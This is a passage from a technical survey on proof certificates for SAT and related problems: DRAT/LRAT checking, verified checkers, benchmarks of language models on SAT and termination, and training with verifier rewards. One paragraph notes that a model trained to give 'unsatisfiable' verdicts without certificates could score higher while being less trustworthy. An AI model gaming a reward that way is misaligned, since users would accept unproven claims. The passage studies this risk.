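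A clause with only one literal is a unit clause, and that literal must be true. Making it true may rule out literals in other clauses, leaving some with a single literal that must also be true. Unit propagation repeats this step until nothing changes or some clause has no literals left, which is called a conflict.

Most modern solvers are conflict-driven. They choose a value for one variable, run unit propagation, and repeat these steps until every variable has a value or a conflict occurs. After a conflict, the solver derives a new clause that follows from the formula and rules out the choices that caused it. The solver adds this learned clause to the formula and undoes some of its choices.

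Suppose a solver starts on the example by setting a to false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so the solver learns the unit clause "a". Now a must be true, so clause 3 forces b to be true, which makes clause 4 false. This conflict doesn't depend on any choice, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

### RUP: clauses that unit propagation can check

A proof of unsatisfiability lists new clauses and ends with the empty clause, which has no literals and so can never be true. The checker must confirm each clause before adding it to the formula. Deciding whether a formula implies a clause is in general as hard as the original problem, so proofs may only add clauses that pass a quick test.

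The basic test is reverse unit propagation, or RUP. To test a clause C, the checker assumes that every literal in C is false and runs unit propagation. If it reaches a conflict, no assignment satisfies the formula while making C false, so the formula implies C.

The proof for the example has two lines, the clause "a" and the empty clause:

- To test "a", assume that a is false. Clause 1 forces b to be true. Clause 2 then has no literals left, so the test succeeds, and "a" becomes clause 5.
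- The empty clause has no literals to assume false. Clause 5 forces a to be true, clause 3 forces b to be true, and clause 4 has no literals left.

The first line is necessary. The original formula has no unit clause, so without clause 5 the propagation for the empty clause could not start.

Every clause that a conflict-driven solver learns passes the RUP test by construction, as *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2024) explains, so the solver can produce a proof by writing its learned clauses to a file. The file doesn't include the solver's choices of variables, so a learned model could make those choices without becoming part of the trusted base.

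### RAT and deletion lines

Solvers also use simplifications that RUP can't justify. These simplifications may add a clause that the formula does not imply, as long as a satisfiable formula stays satisfiable. The RAT (resolution asymmetric tautology) rule covers such steps. One literal l of the new clause C serves as the pivot. For every clause D that contains "not l", the checker joins C to the rest of D. The joined clause must either pass the RUP test or contain both a variable and its negation.

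The checker can safely add C because a satisfiable formula stays satisfiable. If an assignment satisfies the formula but makes C false, flipping the pivot's variable makes l true, and so makes C true. The flip could only make a clause false if that clause contains "not l". For any such clause D, the original assignment satisfied C joined to the rest of D. Since it made C false, it made some literal in the rest of D true. That literal is still true after the flip, so D is too.

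The main use of RAT is to introduce new variables. Buss and Thapen (2019), in *DRAT and Propagation Redundancy Proofs Without New Variables*, give the example of a new variable x that stands for "p and q". Three clauses define it: "x or not p or not q", "not x or p" and "not x or q". The first passes with pivot x because no clause contains "not x" yet. The second has pivot "not x", and only the first clause contains x. Joining these two clauses gives a clause with both p and "not p", so the second passes. The third passes the same way.

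DRAT, the most widely used proof format, combines RAT with deletion lines, which begin with "d" and remove a clause. The checker doesn't test deletions, because removing a clause can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Deletions mainly save memory and time, but they can also affect which later lines are valid. A clause that passes the RUP test still passes when the formula has more clauses, but one extra clause containing the negated pivot can make a RAT step fail. Deleting that clause first may allow the step.

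The standard checker, DRAT-trim, ignores deletions of unit clauses to save time. Heule (2016) warns in *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* that this can make a valid proof invalid, or vice versa.

### LRAT hints and verified checkers

DRAT proofs are easy for solvers to write, but checking them takes a lot of computation because the checker has to find the clauses that propagate. A single line may require thousands of propagations, according to *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016). The paper introduced the LRAT format, which numbers the clauses and adds hints to each line. The hints list the clauses in the order in which they become unit, ending with the one that becomes false. In the example, the hints are 1, 2 for the clause "a" and 5, 3, 4 for the empty clause. For a RAT step, the hints also identify every clause that contains the negated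 pivot.

The checker only has to follow the list of hints. A solver can write them itself, or a program such as DRAT-trim can add them afterwards. Nobody needs to trust the program that adds them, because a wrong hint can only make the check fail.

An LRAT checker is simple enough for a machine-checked proof of its correctness. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built verified checkers in two proof systems, Coq and ACL2. They proved in Coq that a formula is unsatisfiable whenever the checker accepts a proof file for it, no matter what produced the file. In the terms used for self-proving models, the soundness error is zero.

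Later checkers extend the guarantee to the input file and the compiled program. In *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking*, Lammich verifies a checker against a grammar of the input format and down to the low-level code that a compiler turns into machine instructions. The guarantee for another checker, cake_lpr, covers the machine code. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) turns LRAT proofs into Lean theorems.

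The user still has to trust that the formula expresses the right question, and a verified checker may reject some correct proofs.

Unverified checkers remain a risk. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports a soundness defect in DRAT-trim. In the same project, AI agents wrote a new LRAT checker and a proof of its correctness. The checker rejected all five fake proofs that satisfiable formulas were unsatisfiable. In an earlier version, the correctness proof did not cover the checker's output. When a test swapped the instructions that report the verdict, the altered program still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The agents then extended the correctness proof to cover the choice of verdict, but it still does not cover the few lines that print the verdict, which must be trusted.

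### Competition rules and current costs

Developers of early SAT solvers found bugs long after release, because an answer of "unsatisfiable" came with no proof that users could check. Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026), in *Apply All, Prove Once*, credit proofs with much of the improvement since then. The SAT Competition has required proofs in its main track since 2016, and wrong results there are now rare.

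Under the current rules, listed in the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, each main-track solver gets 5,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory per formula. The organisers disqualify any solver that produces a wrong certificate. Solvers that use techniques without certificates can enter an experimental track. The parallel track requires certificates only for satisfiable formulas.

Entrants in the 2025 SAT Competition could choose among three verified checking systems, each with a limit of 45,000 seconds per proof. If the checker ran out of time, the formula counted as unsolved. In *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) estimate that checking a proof takes about as long as solving the formula, and that LRAT checking is much faster. They also report that checkers ran out of memory on some big proofs.

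A verified checker can be as fast as an unverified one. Philipp compared LRAT checkers on 65 large proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes. The verified checker matched the fastest unverified one when each ran on a single thread, and with eight threads it took 38% of that checker's time. It was about eight times as fast as cake_lpr on the smaller proofs, though cake_lpr has the stronger guarantee. These timings come from one laptop that was also doing other work, so they are only indicative.

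Certifying a parallel solver is harder, because many processes exchange learned clauses and each proof line may depend on clauses from another machine. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that Mallob, a solver from a research group in Karlsruhe, won the 2026 parallel track, solving 300 formulas. A version that checked its proofs while running did significantly worse, but it also used a different underlying solver, so the checking may not account for the whole difference. The group has developed a format that lets the machines write and check their parts of a proof in parallel.

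### Pythagorean triples and Schur number five

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is to decide whether one can colour the numbers 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for n = 7,824 but not for n = 7,825.

At one bit per number, a colouring of the first 7,824 numbers takes up less than a kilobyte, while the refutation for 7,825 takes up about 200 terabytes. A language model writing a thousand four-byte tokens per second would need almost 1,600 years to write out the refutation.

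*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) describes how the problem was split into many smaller ones and solved in about two days on 800 processor cores. Anyone can reconstruct the full proof from a published 68-gigabyte certificate, which is smaller than the proof but requires the user to redo much of the computation before checking can begin. Checking the full proof took about four years of processor time, according to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019).

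Schur numbers led to an even larger proof. The Schur number S(k) is the largest m for which one can divide the numbers 1 to m into k groups so that no group contains a, b and a + b, where a and b may be equal. For example, S(2) is 4. The numbers 1 and 2 must be in different groups because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be in the same group as 1 because 2 + 2 = 4. Then 3 must be in the same group as 2 because 1 + 3 = 4. The number 5 can't go in either group because 1 + 4 = 5 and 2 + 3 = 5.

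Heule showed in *Schur Number Five* (2017) that S(5) = 160. The refutation for 161 takes up more than two petabytes even when compressed. Checking it with a formally verified checker took about 36 years of processor time, as *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* also reports.

### The pigeonhole principle and the length of proofs

Such proofs may be long because the problems require it or because solvers miss shorter ones. For some problems and proof rules, mathematicians know which. The resolution rule combines "p or D" with "not p or E" to give "D or E", where D and E stand for the remaining literals. It derives "a" from clauses 1 and 2 of the example. Resolution can refute every unsatisfiable formula, but some formulas require an enormous number of steps.

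The best-known case is the pigeonhole principle, which states that n + 1 pigeons can't each have a separate hole if there are only n holes. Its formula has a variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole, and about n³/2 clauses. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the length of the shortest resolution refutation of this formula grows exponentially with n.

The same limit applies to proofs that use only RUP. Buss and Thapen show that one can replace each RUP step with a series of resolution steps no longer than the total number of literals in the formula. A solver that only learns clauses from conflicts therefore can't refute large pigeonhole formulas in reasonable time, however well it chooses its variables.

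Stephen Cook had already found a way around this in 1976. His proof introduces new variables that describe a smaller version of the problem, in which the last pigeon and the last hole are removed. If another pigeon was in the last hole, it moves to the hole that the last pigeon left. This leaves n pigeons in n − 1 holes, still with no two sharing a hole. The new variable for pigeon i and hole j is true if i was already in j, or if i was in the last hole and the last pigeon was in j. Repeating the step eventually puts two pigeons in one hole, which is a contradiction. The length of the proof grows only as a fixed power of n.

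Resolution with such definitions is called extended resolution. DRAT without its RAT steps is about as strong as resolution, while full DRAT is equivalent to extended resolution because RAT steps can introduce new variables. Buss and Thapen study systems between the two and show that DRAT has short proofs of the pigeonhole principle even without new variables. If deletion is also forbidden, some formulas that have short DRAT proofs require exponentially long ones, so deletion can greatly shorten proofs as well as save memory.

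A solver may not find a short proof even when one exists. For example, dominoes can't cover an n×n chessboard, with n even, that is missing two opposite corners, because each domino covers one black and one white square and the missing corners have the same colour. Every resolution proof of this is exponentially long, and for n = 20 the solver Kissat wrote more than 65 million clauses. Bryant and colleagues instead wrote a program that generates the proof directly, using new variables to keep count modulo 3 from column to column. The program reached n = 140 before its proof exceeded a million clauses.

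The people who wrote that program already knew why the tiling was impossible. In 2019 Buss and Thapen noted that no broadly useful method existed for choosing new variables automatically. Suggesting useful definitions may therefore be a better task for a learned model than writing out a whole refutation.

Nobody has found a family of formulas that provably requires long proofs in extended resolution, but there is good reason to expect that one exists. If some proof format had a polynomial-time checker and a polynomial-length refutation of every unsatisfiable formula, unsatisfiability would be in NP. Every problem in coNP can be translated into a question about whether some formula is unsatisfiable, so NP and coNP would be equal. Most complexity theorists believe that they are not. If they are right, every proof format with a polynomial-time checker has families of formulas whose shortest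 refutations grow faster than any polynomial.

### Pseudo-Boolean proofs and VeriPB

The pigeonhole principle is easy to prove by counting, but counting is awkward to express in clauses. The VeriPB proof format instead uses pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities whose variables must be 0 or 1. For example, the clause "a or not b" becomes a + (1 − b) ≥ 1.

Consider three pigeons and two holes, and let p₁, p₂ and p₃ equal 1 if the corresponding pigeon is in the first hole. No two pigeons may share it, so

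p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1, p₁ + p₃ ≤ 1 and p₂ + p₃ ≤ 1.

Adding these gives 2p₁ + 2p₂ + 2p₃ ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 gives p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≤ 3/2, and because the left side is a whole number, it is at most 1. The second hole also holds at most one pigeon, so the two holes together hold at most two. This contradicts the requirement that each of the three pigeons be in some hole, which makes the total at least three.

Adding multiples of inequalities is the method behind Farkas' lemma, but it is not enough here without rounding, because setting every variable to 1/2 would satisfy all the constraints. The rule that divides and rounds is part of cutting planes, the proof system that VeriPB builds on.

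VeriPB also has a rule that generalises RAT. RAT justifies a constraint that doesn't follow from the others by changing the value of one variable, while VeriPB lets the proof change many variables at once. This makes it possible to justify symmetry breaking, where a solver ignores solutions that are mirror images of others. Documentation on the SAT Competition website also mentions solvers that count and solvers that handle systems of parity equations, but says there is no real reason to use VeriPB for a solver whose reasoning DRAT can already express efficiently.

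Optimisation is another reason to use it. To certify that a solution with objective value c is optimal, the proof gives the solution and then derives a contradiction from the assumption that a better one exists. Deleting constraints needs more care than in DRAT, because it could allow a solution better than any solution to the original problem. *Certifying MIP-based Presolve Reductions for 0-1 Integer Linear Programs* (2024) therefore requires each deleted constraint to be derivable from those that remain. Proof logging has also spread to related tasks, such as counting a formula's satisfying assignments.

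These proofs have exposed errors in established software. In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025), proof logging revealed that the commercial solver Gurobi had wrongly reported optimality nine times, on four problems. An exact-arithmetic version of the solver SCIP gave four wrong results.

Writing the proofs added 10.7% to the median running time, but at least doubled the time for a tenth of the problems. Checking took a median of almost six times as long as solving, and 712 of the 741 proofs passed within ten hours. *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025) found that checking took 10 to 30 times as long as solving on average. These checking times may be out of date, because VeriPB's developers have since rewritten it completely, according to the rules of PB26 (2026), a competition for pseudo-Boolean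 solvers.

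## Solutions and refutations compared as outputs of a model

SAT solvers routinely produce refutations, but a self-proving model would have to find and write them itself or learn to call a solver. A satisfying assignment seems easier for a model to produce. It is always short, whereas no known proof format guarantees a short refutation for every unsatisfiable formula. The refutation of a particular formula may be very long, though the four-clause formula above needed only two lines. Even a short refutation may be hard for a model to find and write without a mistake.

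Mistakes matter more in a refutation than in a search for a solution. A model looking for a satisfying assignment can guess, check the guess by substitution and try again, and it needs only one success. A refutation has to rule out every assignment, and one invalid line can make the whole proof invalid. If each line were independently correct with probability 99%, a 10-line proof would be correct about 90% of the time and a 100-line proof about 37%. These figures are only an illustration, because real models can reread their work and their errors aren't independent.

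Researchers can measure how hard it is to find and write a refutation, separately from the effect of its length, by choosing formulas that don't need long refutations. A formula with ten variables has only 1,024 assignments to rule out, so length is a small obstacle. In 2-SAT, satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas always have short certificates.

Most published tests accept "unsatisfiable" without a proof. A model can give that answer without ruling out a single assignment, so the answer alone proves nothing to the user.

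### Random formulas with up to ten variables

In a random 3-SAT formula, each clause has three literals chosen at random. The ratio of clauses to variables largely determines how hard the formula is to solve. As the ratio rises, the share of formulas that are satisfiable falls from almost all to almost none. Solvers take longest near 4.27 clauses per variable, where about half of the formulas are satisfiable.

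In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested five language models on such formulas, with at most 10 variables and 110 clauses. In the main task, a model had to return a satisfying assignment or report that none exists. A solver checked the assignments, but a model that reported none did not have to prove it. Near the critical ratio, accuracy fell to about 10% for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek R1 did better on the hard formulas than the others did on the easy ones. Its output also grew with the size of the problem, while the others' stayed about the same length.

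The other four models also did better when a larger share of all assignments satisfied the formula, as one would expect if they were partly guessing. R1's accuracy hardly depended on this share.

R1's written reasoning resembled a solver's search. It chose a value for a variable, followed the consequences and backtracked after a conflict. But it often stopped before covering every case. In one example, it tried several branches and concluded that the formula was unsatisfiable, but it had skipped a part of the search that contained a satisfying assignment. It also overlooked clauses, once considering only 47 of 48. A proof checker would have rejected an argument with such a gap.

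Certificates lagged behind verdicts for satisfiable formulas too. R1 often recognised correctly that a hard formula was satisfiable without finding an assignment.

### Matched pairs of formulas

Accuracy on random formulas can be misleading, because a model may learn that formulas with few clauses are usually satisfiable. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) found in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* that most of the 12 models they tested answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the formula. On formulas with 75 variables, these models were nearly always right at 3.5 clauses per variable and nearly always wrong at 5 or more. GPT-5 and o1, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, were the clear exceptions at the higher ratios.

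To test whether models could detect unsatisfiability, Zhang and his coauthors collected unsatisfiable formulas with only 3.5 to 4 clauses per variable, a range where most random formulas are satisfiable. They used 70 formulas of each size, from 5 variables to 140. Detection rates fell as the formulas grew, with sharp drops from 25 variables onwards. Reasoning models did better than the others, but their rates also fell.

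A small edit, such as negating one literal or deleting one clause, turned each unsatisfiable formula into a satisfiable one. A model scores only if it classifies both formulas in a pair correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" gives 50% accuracy on single formulas but 0% on pairs, and guessing at random gives 25% on pairs.

With 25 or more variables, models without extended reasoning typically scored below 20%, which is worse than a coin flip. GPT-5 scored 79% at 25 variables and 35% at 50, but only about 20% of its 50-variable runs finished before the time limit, so the 35% is weak evidence of how well it could do with more time.

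The same test on 2-SAT comes closer to isolating the difficulty of the reasoning. GPT-5 performed well up to 50 variables, the largest size tested. Claude Opus 4 failed on almost every pair beyond 10 variables, mainly because it rarely answered "unsatisfiable". In the experiments by Hazra and colleagues, R1 was nearly perfect on 2-SAT. Some models, but not all, therefore miss unsatisfiability even where short refutations are guaranteed.

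Zhang and colleagues also translated their 3-SAT pairs into questions about whether a graph has a vertex cover of a given size. The correct answers stayed the same, but GPT-5's score at 25 variables fell from 79% to about 27%. The standard translation creates two vertices for each variable and three for each clause, so part of the drop may come from the larger input.

All the pair scores measure verdicts. The prompt asked for an assignment when the answer was "satisfiable", but for "unsatisfiable" it asked only for the number of choices and conflicts in the search. The numbers models reported did not follow the pattern of a real solver's search, so they cannot substitute for a proof.

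The newest model in this study, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### False claims that a formula is satisfiable

Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, studied the direction of the errors made by five open-weight models. They required a checked assignment for every claim that a formula was satisfiable. For unsatisfiable formulas, they scored only the verdict, so a model could get credit without a valid argument.

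Despite the easier scoring, Llama3-70B did much worse on unsatisfiable formulas. Its accuracy was 52.6% on satisfiable formulas of moderate difficulty and 15.9% on unsatisfiable ones. In 80% of its completed answers to the unsatisfiable formulas, it wrongly answered that the formula was satisfiable. The smaller Llama model and OLMo2-13B often made the same mistake, while the two Qwen3 models solved nearly all the unsatisfiable formulas.

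Answers that wrongly claimed satisfiability contained more sentences checking candidate assignments and fewer looking for contradictions, which may explain the errors. Sourav and Balwani therefore gave Llama3-70B a second attempt with a new prompt, which told it to split the problem into cases, work out the consequences and look for a contradiction in each case. This prompt corrected 44 of the 52 false claims, whereas a general request to be careful and try again corrected only 6.

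This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model can write refutations. The new prompt stated that the formula might be unsatisfiable, and every formula in the experiment was unsatisfiable, so a model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would have scored 100%. The share of sentences in which the model searched for contradictions rose from 6.6% to 11.0%, so it seems to have changed its method as well as its answer. But no program checked whether its arguments were valid.

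A false claim of satisfiability is harmless to a user with a checker because no assignment can pass the check, but a false claim of unsatisfiability is dangerous if the user accepts it without a refutation. The bias towards "satisfiable" in these older models therefore leaves some formulas unresolved without misleading such a user. A model trained to give more "unsatisfiable" verdicts could score higher and be less trustworthy, depending on how its training rewards verdicts given without certificates.

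### Machine-checked proofs in ProofGrid

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a benchmark that does check the proofs models write. In its basic writing task, a model receives premises and a goal and must prove that the goal follows. This is equivalent to refuting the premises combined with the negated goal, since the goal follows exactly when that combination is unsatisfiable.

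Models write these proofs in natural deduction, which resembles ordinary mathematical argument. For example, to prove "if A then B", one assumes A and derives B. The prompt explains the language, NDL, and a program checks every step.

The 400 problems are logically small. Three quarters have at most three variables, so a truth table with at most eight rows would settle each one. For 90% of the problems, the shortest correct proof that any model wrote has at most 36 lines. Failures on this task therefore show how hard it is to find and write a proof, even when a short one exists.

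Arkoudas and Batzoglou graded each proof with two checkers. The strict one follows the rules of NDL exactly. The more tolerant one, for example, repairs missing punctuation and accepts a step that derives "B and A" where the proof needs "A and B", but it still rejects steps that don't follow logically. The table shows the results for some of the 24 models.

| Model | Strict checker | Tolerant checker |
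|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% |
| o3 | 53% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% |

Many of the failures under the strict checker were small mistakes. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly explained how to prove one goal, but then parsed "p and q and r" as "(p and q) and r". NDL parses it as "p and (q and r)", so the rule that extracts the left part of a conjunction gave p instead of "p and q", and the proof failed.

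Which score matters depends on how one uses the proofs. If users rely on the tolerant checker, they must also trust its extra rules. A safer design would have an untrusted program repair the model's proof before the strict checker verifies it, much as DRAT-trim can add hints for an LRAT checker. The tolerant score roughly estimates how many proofs such a program might repair.

Other tasks remain hard for models. In ProofGrid's third division, which uses problems from well-known, computationally demanding families, o3 wrote correct proofs for only 22% of the problems and the smaller o4-mini for 6%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that newer models have advanced rapidly, but that some of the benchmark's challenge tasks remain unsolved, especially where a proof depends on the structure of the whole problem.

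In tests, models often wrote an invalid step in a proof but rejected the same step when asked about it separately. Even some of the strongest models did this. This suggests that many errors come from writing a long argument rather than from ignorance of the rules, and that rereading each step in isolation could remove some of them. A checker can already identify the first invalid step, so a model could also use the checker's output to repair the proof.

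### Neural networks built to write resolution proofs

Some earlier systems avoided invalid steps by design. NeuroSAT, a network from 2018, learned to predict whether a formula is satisfiable. Its developers could often extract a satisfying assignment from its internal state, but its predictions of "unsatisfiable" came without proofs. NeuRes, introduced in 2024 by a group at the CISPA research centre in Germany, produces proofs of unsatisfiability as well as satisfying assignments.

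NeuRes represents the formula as a graph and repeatedly chooses two clauses to combine. An ordinary program applies the resolution rule to them and adds the resulting clause to the graph, until it derives the empty clause. Because the network only chooses the clauses, it can't produce an invalid proof step, and it fails only if it never reaches the empty clause. The network learned from proofs generated by a conventional solver and sometimes found shorter ones.

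NeuRes separates finding a proof from writing it correctly. A language model could work the same way by naming two clauses at each step and leaving a program to resolve them. Its proofs would still have to be exponentially long for some formulas, such as those encoding the pigeonhole principle. NeuRes worked on small random formulas and is now mainly of historical interest.

### Programs that run forever

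Termination is another problem with two very different certificates. Suppose a program subtracts 2 from a whole number x as long as x > 0. It always stops, because a whole number can't keep falling and stay positive forever. Here x itself is a ranking function, a quantity that is positive whenever the loop continues and falls by at least 1 each time.

If the loop instead continues while x ≠ 0, then starting from 3, x takes the values 3, 1, −1, −3 and so on. To certify that the loop never stops, it is enough to observe that x starts odd, subtracting 2 keeps it odd, and 0 is even.

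Refuting the claim that a program stops is harder in general than refuting a formula. Every unsatisfiable formula has some refutation, however long. For a program with a fixed input, a record of the run certifies that it stops, but no sound proof format can certify every run that never ends. If one could, we could run the program while searching through all possible certificates, and eventually either the program would stop or we would find a certificate that it never does. This would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

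*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition. A model had to decide whether each program stops on all inputs. If it answered no, it also had to describe an infinite run as a graph of program states, and a separate tool then checked the graph.

GPT-5's verdicts had an F1 score of 0.98 for programs that stop and 0.97 for programs that may not. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. When the models abstained unless ten attempts agreed, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have placed second and third in the competition.

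The certificates were much worse. When GPT-5 correctly identified a program as non-terminating, its certificate passed the check only 41.4% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well. GPT-5 made no formatting errors, so formatting was not the main problem. Some of the rejected certificates may still have been valid, because Sultan and his coauthors used one checking tool, while the competition uses several.

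The competition rules required no certificate for programs that stop. A correct verdict of termination earned two points, while a correct verdict of non-termination earned one point with a valid description and none without. The results therefore don't show how often the models could have written a ranking function. Sultan and colleagues mention earlier work that uses language models to propose such functions, but their experiments don't include this.

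The format of the certificate also affected the results. On 40 short programs that may run forever, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid graph on 80% of first attempts. When asked instead for a formula describing every input that makes the program run forever ("x is odd or x < 0" in the example above), it was right 87% of the time. On 40 other programs involving products and squares, its score fell to 77%.

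These formulas are easier to read than the graphs, but they aren't certificates by themselves. A solver graded each one by comparing it with a human-written answer. A user without that answer would need a proof that the program runs forever on the inputs the formula describes.

### Effort, output length and tools

Test conditions may explain some of these gaps. More effort seems to help, since R1 wrote more on harder formulas and did far better than the models whose output length hardly changed. Most of GPT-5's runs on 50-variable pairs timed out. But a second attempt alone corrected only 6 of Llama3-70B's 52 false claims. Instructions about method made a much larger difference, although they also hinted at the answer.

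Output length can't explain the failures on ProofGrid's basic task, where most proofs fit on a page. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that the same is true of their problems generally, because the problems and expected proofs are short. That holds for the final proof, but a model may have to explore many dead ends before it finds a proof, and the length of its reasoning before the answer is limited too. On formulas with 50 or more variables, it is hard to tell whether a model failed to reason or ran out of room to search.

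None of the SAT studies described here checked a refutation. A more direct test would give current models small formulas, ask for either an assignment or a refutation in a standard format, and check whichever they return. Repeating the test on the same formulas with different reasoning budgets would show how much of the gap is due to the budget.

The strongest objection in practice is that a self-proving model with access to a solver doesn't need to write refutations token by token. A conventional solver labelled every formula in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and modern solvers could also have written proofs for the unsatisfiable ones. In the Merlin-Bench experiment, models that could run code found valid certificates for both unsatisfiable 2-SAT formulas.

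The model would still have to translate the user's question into clauses. If it adds a constraint that doesn't belong, the solver may return a valid refutation of the wrong formula.

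## Training models with a certificate checker as the reward

A checker can grade any number of attempts even if no one knows the correct answers in advance, so it can also be used to train a model to write certificates. Amit and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In Transcript Learning, the model imitates certificates that the verifier accepts. In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF), the model writes its own certificates, and training reinforces the ones that pass.

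### Transcript Learning

A transcript contains the model's answer, the verifier's queries and the model's replies. When the verifier is a certificate checker, the transcript is just the answer and the certificate, such as 18 and (4, −5) for the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198. Transcript Learning needs a supply of accepted transcripts. If an efficient algorithm finds the certificates, as the extended Euclidean algorithm does, running it provides that supply.

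The method maximises the agreement A(θ), the probability that a model with parameters θ writes exactly the transcript in the training data. The verifier accepts all of these transcripts, so A(θ) is a lower bound on the model's Verifiability.

Let αₛ be the probability that the model gives to the s-th token it has to write, given the input and everything before that token. If there are m such tokens, the probability of the whole transcript is the product of α₁ to αₘ. The gradient, which is the direction of steepest increase, is

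∇A(θ) = E[(α₁·α₂·…·αₘ) · (∇log α₁ + ∇log α₂ + … + ∇log αₘ)],

where E is the average over inputs and their transcripts. The formula follows from the identity ∇P = P·∇log P. Each training step takes one input and transcript, computes the expression in square brackets and moves the parameters a little in that direction. Ordinary language-model training uses the same sum without the product in front.

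Agreement is stricter than Verifiability. Suppose the training data give (4, −5) as the certificate for 252 and 198 half the time and (−7, 9) the other half. No model can then agree with the data more than half the time on this input, even though the checker accepts both pairs. Using one fixed certificate for each input is therefore better.

Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning reaches an expected Verifiability of at least 1 − ε within 4C²B²L²/ε² steps, under these assumptions:

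- A(θ) is concave, so it has no local peaks below the maximum.
- Some parameter vector of length at most B achieves an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2.
- The gradient of each token's log-probability has length at most L.
- The prover writes at most C tokens.

The bound is lower for short certificates, since doubling C quadruples the number of steps. The theorem's main weakness is its assumption that A(θ) is concave, which Amit and colleagues acknowledge does not hold for neural networks in general. It can't hold for all parameter values unless A(θ) is constant, because a concave function that falls in some direction keeps falling at least as fast, and a probability can't fall below zero. The theorem therefore doesn't predict how real training will go.

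### Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback

In RLVF, the model writes an answer and replies to the verifier's queries. If the verifier accepts, training makes the tokens the model has just written more likely. If the verifier rejects, the parameters stay the same. Let Acc be 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 otherwise, and let pₛ be the probability that the model gave to the s-th token it wrote. Then

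∇Ver(θ) = E[Acc · (∇log p₁ + ∇log p₂ + … + ∇log pₘ)].

This is the gradient of Verifiability itself, so the model gets credit for any valid certificate. The formula has no product in front because the model generates the transcripts, so the more likely ones already come up more often.

RLVF only works if the model already succeeds some of the time, because otherwise Acc is always 0 and the model doesn't change. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts would need about 490 batches of 2,048 attempts to get one useful update. The verifier also outputs only a yes or no at the end, so an almost correct certificate gets the same reward as nonsense. Amit and colleagues therefore suggest using Transcript Learning until the model succeeds occasionally, then RLVF. They leave the convergence of RLVF as an open question.

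Training a model to recognise valid certificates does not solve this problem. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter language model to score Hamiltonian cycles above other sequences. A Hamiltonian cycle visits every vertex of a graph once and returns to the start. The model ranked them correctly 99.3% of the time on new graphs, but when asked to generate a cycle, it never produced a correct one, even for graphs from its training data.

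Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a close relative of RLVF, is now a standard way to train language models, including those that write Lean proofs. But the reward often comes from comparing the model's answer with a known one. This can make the model more accurate without giving users any evidence they can check.

### Results for the greatest common divisor

Amit and colleagues tested both methods on greatest common divisors, with Bézout coefficients as the certificate. They trained transformers with 6.3 million parameters from scratch on pairs of integers up to 10,000, with small integers more common than large ones. They wrote numbers in base 210, which is 2·3·5·7, because earlier work found that a base with many prime factors makes the divisor easier to learn. They tested the models on 1,000 new pairs.

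| Training | Correct answers | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with annotations | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to write certificates lowered the models' accuracy by about one percentage point. With plain Transcript Learning, the model gave a correct answer but an invalid certificate for 38.5% of the pairs.

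The paper is inconsistent about how much RLVF helped. Verifiability rises from 60.3% to 78.3% in the table of results but from 40% to 79.3% in the text, and a figure caption gives a starting point of 48%. With 1,000 test pairs, chance could explain the difference between the two final values, but not the differences between the starting points. The gain could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 39 points. The paper also gives two sizes for the training set, about one million examples in one place and about ten million in another.

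The RLVF run took four million iterations and more than a month on one GPU, while the runs with annotations each took 100,000 iterations and about 75 minutes. These times may not apply to large pretrained models, which start out far better at arithmetic.

An annotation is the start of the calculation that leads to the certificate. The model writes the first T steps of the extended Euclidean algorithm before it writes the coefficients. A simple program then removes these steps and passes only the answer and the coefficients to the verifier, so annotations can't affect soundness.

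Verifiability rose as T increased. All the models proved more answers than they could have by only carrying out the written steps, which would work only for pairs on which Euclid's algorithm finishes within T steps. But annotations require a known method that is short enough to write out, and the steps a SAT solver takes to find a refutation may fill gigabytes.

### Backward data generation

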